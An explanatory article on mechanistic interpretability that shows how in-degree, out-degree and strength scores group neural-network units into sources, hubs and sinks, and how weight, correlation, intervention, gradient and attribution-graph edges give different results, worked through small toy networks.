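# In-degree, out-degree and related influence scores for grouping the units of a neural network

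## Units, directed graphs and the two degrees

In graph theory, a directed graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, which are arrows from one node to another. A node's in-degree is the number of edges that end at it, and its out-degree is the number that start there. Researchers who study trained neural networks adapt these counts to group a network's parts. They treat each part as a node and give each edge a number for how strongly one part influences another. They then add up the numbers on each node's incoming and outgoing edges separately, and group nodes with similar totals. A source has strong outgoing influence and little incoming influence, a sink has the reverse, and a hub has strong influence in both directions.

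There is no standard method, and studies differ in which parts of the network they treat as units, how they measure influence and what threshold they use for a high score. Two papers that both report hubs may therefore have counted different things.

### How a network computes

A neural network works in layers. The input is a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The second layer does the same with the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. In symbols, the activation of neuron j is

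z_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij z_i + b_j)

where the z_i are the activations one layer down, w_ij is the weight from i to j, b_j is a constant and φ is the nonlinear function. An algorithm sets the weights during training, by many small corrections. Nobody decides what an individual neuron will respond to, so people have to find out afterwards. The field that tries to do so is mechanistic interpretability.

Language models are mostly transformers, which have a slightly different plan. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the idea of this vector as a "residual stream" that every layer reads from and adds to. Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work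 in parallel and carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) contains ordinary neurons and handles each position separately. If x_0 stands for the stream at the start, the first attention layer and the first MLP layer give

x_1 = x_0 + Σ_h h(x_0)

x_2 = x_1 + m(x_1)

where the sum runs over the heads h, and m is the MLP layer. The pattern repeats until a last matrix converts the stream into a score for every token that could come next.

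Those plus signs change which edges the network's graph can have. In a plain layered network, a neuron in layer 1 can influence layer 3 only through layer 2. In a transformer, layer 1's output is still part of the sum that layer 3 reads, so any unit can influence any later unit directly. A model with n units in sequence has up to n(n − 1)/2 edges, few of which correspond to a single weight. Most have to be calculated from what one unit adds to the residual stream and how another responds to it.

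### What can serve as a unit

Neurons are the obvious candidates for units, and early interpretability work often studied them one at a time, but a neuron seldom represents a single concept. Networks represent many concepts as overlapping directions in activation space, where a direction is a particular pattern across many neurons. This is called superposition, and it leaves many neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls explanations at the level of neurons "fragile and often misleading" for this reason. Superposition also makes degree counts harder to interpret, because a polysemantic neuron has the edges of every concept it takes part in and can look like a hub without being one for any single concept.

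Attention heads are bigger units, and a model has far fewer of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a 2023 study that traced one small grammatical skill, identifying the indirect object of a clause, to a circuit of interacting heads. A graph of heads is small enough to draw in full, but its nodes are coarse because a single head may perform different functions on different text.

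Much recent research uses learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few ingredients at a time, as *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) explains. It rewrites a vector of activations x as

x ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + …

The d's are directions from a large dictionary that stays fixed after training. The f's measure how active each direction is on the current input, and all but a few of them are zero. Each direction is a feature, and many features match a human concept more closely than any neuron does. Researchers can also choose directions in other ways, for example by tying each one to a word in the model's vocabulary, and use those as nodes.

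Features have their own problem because the dictionary is not unique. Two SAEs can divide the same activations differently, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* concludes that features are underdetermined as mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* adds that an SAE may split one concept across several features or merge several related concepts into one. Neurons therefore remain an option. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites work from the same year that traces circuits directly between neurons, without learned features.

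After choosing a kind of unit, a researcher also has to decide how many nodes each unit gets. A feature can be active at many token positions, and if each position counts as a separate node, the graph grows with the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* avoids this by averaging activations over a whole conversation turn, which leaves one set of nodes per turn and layer. A feature that appeared as two hundred weakly connected nodes could then appear as one well-connected node, even though the model hasn't changed.

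A list of features, however good, doesn't show how the model computes one feature from another. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* argues that SAEs treat the layers themselves as black boxes and give little insight into how a feature comes about. Edges between features are an attempt to supply this information.

### Degree and strength

The matrix A holds all the edges. Its entry A_ij is the weight of the edge from unit i to unit j, which represents the influence of i on j. This weight may come from the network's parameters, from a statistical relation between activations, or from how much changing one unit affects another. For example, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) multiplies the sensitivity of feature j to feature i by the activation of i. The arithmetic that follows is the same in every case.

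Adding up the weights gives a unit its two strengths:

in-strength of j = Σ_i A_ij

out-strength of j = Σ_k A_jk

The first formula sums a column of the matrix and the second a row. For the degrees, the researcher first picks a threshold τ and drops every edge below it, then counts what is left:

in-degree of j = the number of units i with A_ij ≥ τ

out-degree of j = the number of units k with A_jk ≥ τ

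An example with six units illustrates this. Units a and b are in layer 1, c and d in layer 2, and e and f in layer 3. Ten edges connect them, all with positive weights, and two (a→e and b→f) skip a layer, as the residual stream allows. Each unit's row in the table shows which units it influences, and its column shows which units influence it.

| From / to | a | b | c | d | e | f | Out-strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
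| a | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-strength | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Unit c receives 0.9 from a and 0.8 from b, so its in-strength is 1.7, the highest of the six. It sends 0.7 to e and 0.9 to f, so its out-strength is 1.6, tied with b's for the highest. Both margins of the table add up to 4.6, because every edge leaves one unit and enters another.

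Now drop the edges under 0.5. Five survive: a→c, b→c, b→d, c→e and c→f.

| Unit | In-degree | Out-degree | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | source |
| b | 0 | 2 | source |
| c | 2 | 2 | hub |
| d | 1 | 0 | sink |
| e | 1 | 0 | sink |
| f | 1 | 0 | sink |

Unit c, with degrees (2, 2), is the only unit with both incoming and outgoing edges, and it is the hub of this small network. The roles of a, b, e and f depend largely on which layers the example includes, since no layer comes before a and b or after e and f. Unit d has connections to e (0.1) and f (0.2), and is a sink only because the threshold removes both.

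Thresholding can also hide differences in strength. If all ten edges are kept, c and d both have degrees (2, 2), which makes d as much a hub as c, even though c has strengths of 1.7 in and 1.6 out and d has only 0.7 and 0.3. Strengths, however, don't show how many edges contribute to them, since one large edge can have the same total as a dozen small ones.

The choice of units can distort the graph more than either. Suppose an SAE splits c into two features, each with half of c's influence in both directions. Each half then receives 0.45 from a and 0.4 from b, and sends 0.35 to e and 0.45 to f. All these edges fall below 0.5, so the hub disappears and only b→d remains. The network's computation hasn't changed, but the graph no longer shows that most of the influence passed through c.

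### From friendship counts to causal flow

Degree counts come from social-network analysis. In a survey where the members of a school class name their friends, each answer can be drawn as an arrow from one child to another. The number of arrows pointing at a child is a rough measure of popularity, and the number pointing away is a rough measure of gregariousness. These counts were the earliest measure of "centrality", or importance within a network, and are still the simplest.

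One early application to neural networks is Anil Seth's *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior* (2005), in which networks controlled a simulated head and eye to keep the gaze fixed on a target. The model came from Seth and Edelman's *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks* (2004), which used evolutionary algorithms to produce the controllers. Such algorithms vary a population of candidate networks and keep the ones that perform best. Some populations evolved under simple conditions and others under rich ones, with more complex surroundings and a more complex head-eye system. The networks from rich conditions behaved more flexibly and robustly.

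In the 2005 paper, Seth wanted to study how the units of such networks affect one another during behavior, without damaging or disturbing the units. He used Granger causality, a method from econometrics. *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* defines one variable as Granger-causing another if its past helps to predict the other beyond what the other's own past provides. The procedure is to record every unit over time and fit a regression that predicts each unit from earlier values of the units. If the past of i improves the prediction of j by a statistically significant amount, an edge goes from i to j.

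Each unit in the resulting graph has an in-degree and an out-degree. *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis*, the manual for Seth's software toolbox, defines the causal flow of a node as its out-degree minus its in-degree. A node with a strongly positive flow is a causal source, and a node with a strongly negative flow is a causal sink. The toolbox also computes a weighted version, out-strength minus in-strength.

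Seth found that networks capable of rich adaptive behavior had a higher density of causal interactions than networks with simpler behavior, and a stronger causal flow from sensory inputs to motor outputs. Their sources and sinks were also arranged differently. He reports that the analysis could predict how lesions, meaning deliberate damage to a network, would affect its function. This result is the most important one for the method because Granger causality is a statistical relation, and an unrecorded third unit that drives both i and j can create an edge between them even if neither influences the other. A lesion tests the prediction by damaging the network. The evidence comes from simulated controllers with one task, which are very different from a language model.

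After the weak edges are removed, unit a has a causal flow of +1, b has +2, and d, e and f have −1 each. The hub c scores 2 − 2 = 0, the same as a unit with no connections, so causal flow separates sources from sinks but doesn't identify hubs. Adding the two degrees instead gives c the highest score, 4, but b, with two outgoing edges, ties with any unit that has only two incoming edges. Grouping units into sources, hubs and sinks therefore requires both degrees.

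The difference score is still in use. *Causal network analysis-based assessment of gray matter alteration*, a brain-imaging study of patients after radiotherapy, subtracts in-degree from out-degree to distinguish regions that act as causal sources from those that act as targets. The terminology, however, has never been standardized. *Model-free reconstruction of neuronal network connectivity from calcium imaging signals* (2012) adds up the transfer entropy, an information-theoretic relative of Granger causality, that reaches each node from all the others. This sum is an in-strength. The paper describes nodes with a high total as "causal sinks", but it also calls the top 20 in each network hubs. Under the definitions used for the six units, a high in-strength alone would make these nodes candidates for sinks, and their outgoing edges would be needed to tell whether any were hubs.

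### What the grouping is for

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, an SAE for a frontier model may need tens or hundreds of millions of features, and no team can study them all. Researchers can use a pair of scores for each unit to rank the units and choose a few to study first. In the six-unit network, c touches four of the five edges that survive the threshold, so someone with time to examine only one unit would start there.

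Researchers also hope to use the degrees to draw a first map of the units' roles. A source might be a unit that detects something many later units need, and a sink might be one that gathers evidence just before the output. These guesses infer function from position, so each needs checking against what the unit responds to and how the network behaves without it. Some recent work on language models relies on the same kind of guess in its measurements. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses degree centrality to look for critical "hub" nodes in attribution graphs, which estimate how features affect one another on a single prompt, and feeds the average and maximum to a classifier. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) labels every node of its attribution graphs with its in-degree, out-degree and their total, on the view that these numbers capture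 both the node's functional role and its local importance.

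## What an edge can mean: weights, statistical dependence and intervention

A unit's degrees depend on where the entries of the matrix A come from. In a weight graph, they come from the network's parameters alone; in a dependence graph, from statistical relations between activations, such as correlations; and in a causal graph, from how changing one unit affects another. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 position paper on adapting methods from brain research to mechanistic interpretability, matches these graphs with the neuroscientific terms structural, functional and effective connectivity. The terms refer, respectively, to nerve fibers between brain regions, regions being active at the same times, and one region driving another, and these don't always occur together.

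Even a network of four units can have very different graphs. Suppose that unit a passes its value on to b and c, and that the output y adds up b and c but can't go above 1:

b = a

c = a

y = min(1, b + c)

If a is 1, so are b, c and y, and if a is 0, they are all 0. Either b or c alone would be enough to make y 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used this kind of capped sum to show how common importance measures can fail.

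### Weight graphs

In a plain layered network, the edge from i to j can simply be the weight w_ij. In a transformer, most edges run through the residual stream instead. Each neuron has a vector of output weights, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation, and a vector of input weights, by which it multiplies the stream. The edge from i to j is the product of i's output weights u_i and j's input weights r_j:

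V_ij = u_i · r_j = Σ_k u_ik r_jk

Researchers call this a virtual weight. For example, if u_i is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and r_j is (1, 0.5, 2), the virtual weight is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1. The largest number in r_j contributes nothing, because i adds nothing to that part of the stream.

Cosine similarity divides the product by the lengths of the two vectors, which here gives 1/(1 × 2.29), or about 0.44. The result is always between −1 and 1 and depends only on how well the vectors align, so it suits directions that have no natural length, such as a direction for a concept. A high cosine with a neuron's input weights means the neuron is sensitive to the direction, and a high cosine with its output weights means the neuron adds to the direction when active. However, a neuron with large weights gets the same score as one with tiny weights that point the same way.

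A weight graph can be computed by matrix multiplication without running the model, and it is the same for every prompt. In the four-unit network it has four edges, each with a weight of 1: a→b, a→c, b→y and c→y. Units b and c are small hubs because each has one incoming and one outgoing edge.

In a large model, many of the edges that a degree count includes may be meaningless. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that two learned features in Anthropic's models can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the edge never affects what the model does. They call this interference. In a small 18-layer model, a feature that promotes the names of games had many of its strongest connections to features with no clear relation to games.

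Ameisen and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to study a narrow task. For two-digit addition, they kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the remaining edges made sense. The other was to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together:

V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Here a_i and a_j are the features' activations, and E is the average over a large body of text. An edge between features that are never active together gets a value of zero. The formula made the game feature's connections easier to interpret, but it gave some extremely small virtual weights a high rank. It also removes important inhibitory connections, because if feature i reliably silences feature j, the two are never active together. The new edges depend on the text as well as the weights, so the graph is partly a graph of statistical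 dependence.

### Dependence graphs

The simplest dependence graph uses the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two units' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a graph for a language model processing a text. Each neuron has one activation per token, and the edge between two neurons is the correlation between their series of activations, so a different text gives a different graph. The paper tests whether the graph can be used to predict how well the model predicts the text.

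*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure to models that process images and text, with a separate graph for each layer. It cautions that the result isn't "a literal wiring diagram of the model". This matters because a transformer computes all the values in a layer's output in parallel, so none of them can affect another. Every edge in a graph of one layer must therefore have another explanation, such as a shared input.

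Units b and c show how this happens. If a is 0 on some prompts and 1 on others, all four units have the same value on each prompt, so all six pairs have a correlation of 1. A correlation graph therefore has six edges, while the weight graph has only four. One of the two extra edges connects b and c, which don't influence each other and are correlated only because both copy a. The other connects a and y, and reflects a real but indirect influence.

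Correlation is also symmetric, so the edge from i to j always equals the edge from j to i. Each unit's in-strength therefore equals its out-strength, and all four units have degrees of (3, 3). A researcher who wants to identify sources and sinks must get the direction from other information, such as the order of the layers or time lags, as in Seth's Granger analysis. Adding a direction this way still doesn't rule out a common cause behind the two units' activity.

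Other statistics have the same weakness. Co-activation, which measures how often two features are active on the same token, suits learned features because they are usually zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, and is more general than correlation. If j is the square of i, and i is negative as often as it is positive, their correlation can be zero while their mutual information is high. In the four-unit network, if a is 0 or 1 equally often, every pair has one bit of mutual information, including b and c.

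Dependence graphs can also miss influence. A unit with the same activation on every token has no measurable correlation with anything, but it may still influence later units.

The advantage of measuring statistical dependence is that it takes little compute. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model from input to output) gives every unit's activations on a given text, and the rest is arithmetic on those recordings. For n units there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Mutual information needs more text than correlation because it requires estimating how often each combination of activations occurs.

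### Effective information

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, turned mutual information into a causal measure by randomizing the units first. They force every unit in a layer to take random values, independently of the others and with maximum entropy, which means that every value is equally likely. They then measure the mutual information between this layer, L1, and the next, L2:

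EI = I(L1, L2) | do(L1 = H^max)

This quantity is the effective information. The "do" means that the researcher sets the values instead of observing them. The noise has no cause inside the network, so any information that L2 shares with it must have passed through the connections. Clinical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason.

Marrow and colleagues split effective information into two parts. Sensitivity is the sum of the information that each connection would carry if it were the only one. Degeneracy is the information lost because connections to the same unit overlap, and they calculate it by subtraction:

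EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

Suppose separate coin flips set b and c to 0 or 1. Alone, each would determine y and carry one bit about it, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. Together they carry only 0.81 bits, because y is 1 in three of the four combinations, and y = 1 doesn't reveal whether b, c or both were 1. The degeneracy is the difference, 1.19 bits. The false edge between b and c also disappears, since the flips are independent. But half of the time, the flips put the network in a state that never occurs when it runs normally, such as b = 1 and c = 0.

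The method also shows why a larger weight doesn't always mean a stronger influence. For a connection to a unit with a sigmoid (S-shaped) activation function, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.72. Larger weights push the receiving unit to its upper or lower limit, where it responds less to changes. A weight graph would rank such connections in the wrong order.

Effective information is hard to compute, however. Marrow and colleagues used 10 million noise samples for each measurement, which was enough only for layers about six units wide, while a layer of a language model has thousands of units. To study handwritten digit recognition, they shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels and left out half of the digits.

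### Ablation and patching

Most causal graphs of language models come from interventions that change a single unit on real text. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

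They generally recommend a third option, activation patching, which replaces an activation with the same unit's activation on another prompt. In one of their examples, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one component with its saved value. If the prediction shifts from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask about a location, so patching preserves those properties, which ablation would also disturb.

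These experiments usually measure a component's effect on the model's output. To get an edge from i to j, a researcher records the change in j instead:

A_ij = |activation of j with i changed − activation of j in the normal run|

Changing unit i and running the network once shows i's effect on all later units, so measuring n units takes about n forward passes per prompt. These are total effects, which include influence that passes through other units. Path patching isolates the direct effect of i on j by changing only i's contribution to j's input, but it takes a separate run for each edge. According to *A Path Already Walked*, testing all pairs between two groups of components takes a number of evaluations proportional to the number of prompts times the sizes of both groups. With 100 prompts and 1,000 units in each group, that product is 100 million.

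Even total effects take too much computation to measure for every small unit in a large model, because each unit needs its own forward pass. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Working backward from the output can reduce the number of runs. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) removed or weakened the outgoing weights of units in image classifiers. They kept a unit if the score for a chosen class dropped by a statistically significant amount, which avoided the need for an arbitrary threshold. In the layer before, they then tested only the connections to units they had kept. When they varied how much they weakened the weights, 98% to 100% of the selected units stayed the same.

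Consistent results can still be misleading if units can compensate for each other. In the four-unit network with a = 1, setting b to 0 gives y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so ablating b alone shows no edge from b to y. Setting c to 0 also leaves y unchanged, but setting both to 0 drops y to 0. Mean ablation can miss this joint effect. If a is 0 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, b and c each average 0.5, and replacing both with their averages leaves y at min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

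Real models have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that normally do little for a task but take over when a researcher disables the head that performs it. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. An edge that shrinks to about 30% of its size could easily fall below a threshold.

The direction of patching also matters. Noising inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean prompt, and a drop in performance shows that the component is necessary. Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and a recovery shows that the component is sufficient (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). If the corrupted run has a = 0, setting b back to 1 raises y from 0 to 1. Denoising therefore finds the edges from b and c to y, which noising misses. For an AND gate, where y needs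 both b and c, noising finds both edges and denoising finds neither.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to classify edges in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They labeled an edge OR if only denoising detected it, AND if only noising did, and ADDER if both did. Removing a single OR edge had little effect on the output, but this is partly true by definition, since an edge counts as OR only if noising did not detect it. A more informative result is that OR gates received nearly all their edges from components with the same function, while AND gates typically combined different functions. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they are likely to underestimate the degrees of components that duplicate one another.

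Some methods give identical units different degrees. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those with little effect. On a toy transformer with an OR gate, the algorithm removed the first input it tested and kept the second. In the four-unit network, testing b first would make b a sink and c a hub, and testing c first would reverse these roles.

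### Gradients and Jacobians

A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes in response to a tiny change in another. Researchers can calculate the gradients of one quantity with respect to all earlier units in a single backward pass, the procedure that training also uses. Attribution patching multiplies each gradient by the change that patching would make:

estimated effect of i = (x_i′ − x_i) × ∂y/∂x_i

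Here x_i is the unit's activation on the original prompt and x_i′ is its activation on the other prompt. Kramár and colleagues estimate the effects of all nodes on the output for a pair of prompts with only two forward passes and one backward pass. A graph with edges between units takes more computation, because each receiving unit replaces y in turn, which requires a separate backward pass.

The estimate assumes that y responds linearly. When b and c are both 1, their sum is 2, well above the limit, and a tiny change to either leaves y at 1, so the gradient is 0 for both. It is also 0 for a, even though setting a to 0 would reduce y to 0. The table gives each unit's in-degree and out-degree, counting every nonzero edge. The ablation, denoising and gradient edges include indirect effects.

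| Kind of edge | a | b | c | y | Model runs per prompt for n units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | none |
| Correlation across prompts | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1 forward |
| Zero ablation at a = 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | n + 1 forward |
| Denoising from a = 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | n + 2 forward |
| Gradient at a = 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 forward, up to n backward |

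These rows all describe the same network, but unit b is a hub according to the weights and denoising, and a sink according to ablation and the gradient. The output y has two incoming edges in the weight graph and none in the gradient graph.

Averaging over prompts can recover some of the missing edges. The matrix that holds the gradients from one group of activations to another is a Jacobian, and *A Path Already Walked* uses it to define an edge from an upstream component a to a downstream component b:

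EC_ab = E‖J_ba‖²

J_ba contains the derivatives of b's activations with respect to a's. The double bars and exponent denote the sum of its squared entries, and E denotes the average over prompts. For two single neurons, this is the average squared derivative. In the four-unit network, the edge from b to y is 0 if a is 1 on every prompt. If a is 0 on half of the prompts, the derivative is 1 on those prompts and the edge is 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, so the measure can't distinguish excitation from inhibition. It also makes weak edges much weaker, since a derivative of 0.1 contributes only 0.01.

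The position paper works out the derivative for a gated neuron, a type with two sets of input weights, w_g and w_u. Its activation is φ(g)u, where g = w_g · x and u = w_u · x are two weighted sums of the residual stream x, and φ is a nonlinear function. The edge from a direction v to this neuron on one prompt is

[(φ′(g) u w_g + φ(g) w_u) · v]²

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Because g and u change with the prompt, the same direction can have a strong edge on one text and almost none on another. A weight graph would instead have two constant numbers for this pair, w_g · v and w_u · v. The position paper calls EC a local proxy for effective connectivity, "not an intervention", and reports no experiments on transformers.

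Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways in which gradients miss important nodes. One is saturation, as in the capped sum, which they found especially in the part of an attention head that determines which positions it attends to. The other is cancellation. If a unit's direct and indirect effects are large but nearly opposite, a small error in estimating one can make the estimated total far too small.

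Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared gradient estimates with exact patching. In an illustration with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Errors on a single prompt tended to have the same sign, and estimates for the same components tended to be wrong on other prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues measured a few components exactly and used the results to correct the rest. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than a method that took as long but used all its exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. They studied effects on the output, not edges between units. If errors in edge estimates also tend to have the same sign, they will tend to add up in degree scores instead of canceling out.

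Another remedy is to compare the network with a reference state instead of looking only at tiny changes. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT divides the difference in output between the two states among the inputs. With all units at 0 as the reference, b and c each get 0.5. Integrated gradients averages the gradient while scaling the inputs up from the reference. It gives the same scores if b and c rise together, but it needs several backward passes.

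### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues build each attribution graph for a single prompt. They use a stand-in for the model in which the effects of features on one another add up exactly.

They first train a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder replaces the layer's computation, which removes the layer's nonlinear functions from the path between one feature and the next. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

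They then run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position takes from the others. They also record the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. They freeze both, so the stand-in uses the recorded values as constants. The transcoder's output never matches the original's exactly, so they add error nodes that supply the difference. In their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the normalized error was 21.7%. With the error nodes, the stand-in has the same activations and output as the original on this prompt.

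The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_st = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st adds up all the paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If s has an activation of 2 and w_st is 0.3, the edge is 0.6. The edges into a feature, with their signs, add up to its total input before its activation threshold. A signed in-strength therefore has a direct meaning in these graphs, but out-strength has no such interpretation.

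One backward pass computes all the edges into one target. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that does this for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training the transcoder takes far more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a 9-billion-parameter model and 5 million features.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate edges between the model's own MLP neurons, so they don't have to train a transcoder. They freeze the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and part of each neuron's activation function. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's behavior on a test of subject-verb agreement.

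In an attribution graph, error nodes and the nodes for the prompt's tokens never receive edges, so their in-degree is always zero. Output nodes have no outgoing edges, so their out-degree is always zero. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers usually prune it to the parts that most influence the output. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had 236 nodes with light pruning and 27 with heavy pruning. Pruning can remove most of the edges of a highly connected feature if they don't affect the next token.

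The stand-in can also compute its answer differently from the original model. To check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is far from perfect but good evidence that the graphs capture real influence. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change and became much worse over many layers.

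A graph computed with frozen attention patterns doesn't show why the model moved information from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction. But the model attended to that name because it came after an earlier "Aunt", and the graph doesn't include this step. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. Features that work mainly by directing attention will therefore have out-degrees that are too low.

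Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When suppression brings a feature to zero, it doesn't appear in the graph unless a researcher adds it by hand, so the edges that suppressed it are missing too. Paths from b and c can be missing for the same reason. A network can compute the capped sum with a hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − b − c) and an output y = 1 − h. When b and c are both 1, h is 0, and an attribution graph that leaves out h has no path from b or c to y.

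## Turning edges into scores and judging when a score is high

The six-unit example started from a finished matrix of positive numbers. Real measurements are signed, often differ between prompts, and have a scale that depends on the method. A researcher has to turn them into a score for each unit and then decide which scores are high. *A Path Already Walked* describes the freedom in these choices as the main methodological risk of graph analysis, since the threshold, the prompts chosen and the baseline can each change the result.

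### Signs

Suppose that b suppresses c instead of exciting it, so the edge b→c is −0.8. If the signs stay in the sum, b's out-strength is −0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, the same as for a unit with no edges. Taking absolute values restores it to 1.6 but hides that half of b's influence is suppression. Setting negative edges to zero leaves b with 0.8. The remaining option is to build separate graphs from the positive and negative edges, which gives b an out-strength of 0.8 in each. This keeps the most information, but every unit has four scores instead of two.

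Absolute values can also overstate the influence on a unit when its inputs cancel. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer with a feature that responds to newlines in computer code. The feature's largest positive inputs came from the token's position in the text, which seemed to have little to do with newlines. But position also reached the feature through the attention layer, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two inputs added up to a roughly constant amount. An in-strength based on absolute values would count both as major influences.

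### Thresholds

Lowering the threshold in the six-unit example from 0.5 to 0.15 adds two edges, b→f and d→f, each with weight 0.2. The table gives each unit's in-degree and out-degree.

| Unit | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| b | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| c | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| d | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| e | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| f | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |

Unit b now has a higher out-degree than c, and f has the highest in-degree. Unit d used to be a sink, but it now has both incoming and outgoing edges, so it counts as a hub if one of each is enough.

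A researcher can keep a fixed share of the edges, such as the strongest 10%, instead of using a fixed threshold. *A Path Already Walked* recommends matching this share across models, because a model with larger weights will have more edges at the same threshold and so appear to have more hubs. It also recommends reporting how the results change with the threshold.

Other settings can affect edge counts as much. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a model trained on data from individual cells. Tracing 30 selected features produced an average of 1,737 edges per feature, while tracing 4,065 features at the same layer produced an average of 343. The selection may account for part of the gap, but the larger analysis also followed each feature into 3 later layers instead of 12 and used 20 cells per feature instead of 200. A feature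 with 1,000 edges would be below average in the smaller analysis but in the top 2% in the larger one.

Adding up the weights avoids the threshold, but then thousands of very weak edges can outweigh a few strong ones.

### Averaging over prompts

Most edges vary from prompt to prompt, so the result depends on the order in which a researcher averages over prompts, applies the threshold and takes absolute values. An edge that is 0.9 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others averages 0.09, below both thresholds in the example. A researcher who applies the threshold to each prompt first will find an edge that exists on 10% of prompts. An edge that is 0.8 on half of the prompts and −0.8 on the other half averages 0, but its average absolute value is 0.8.

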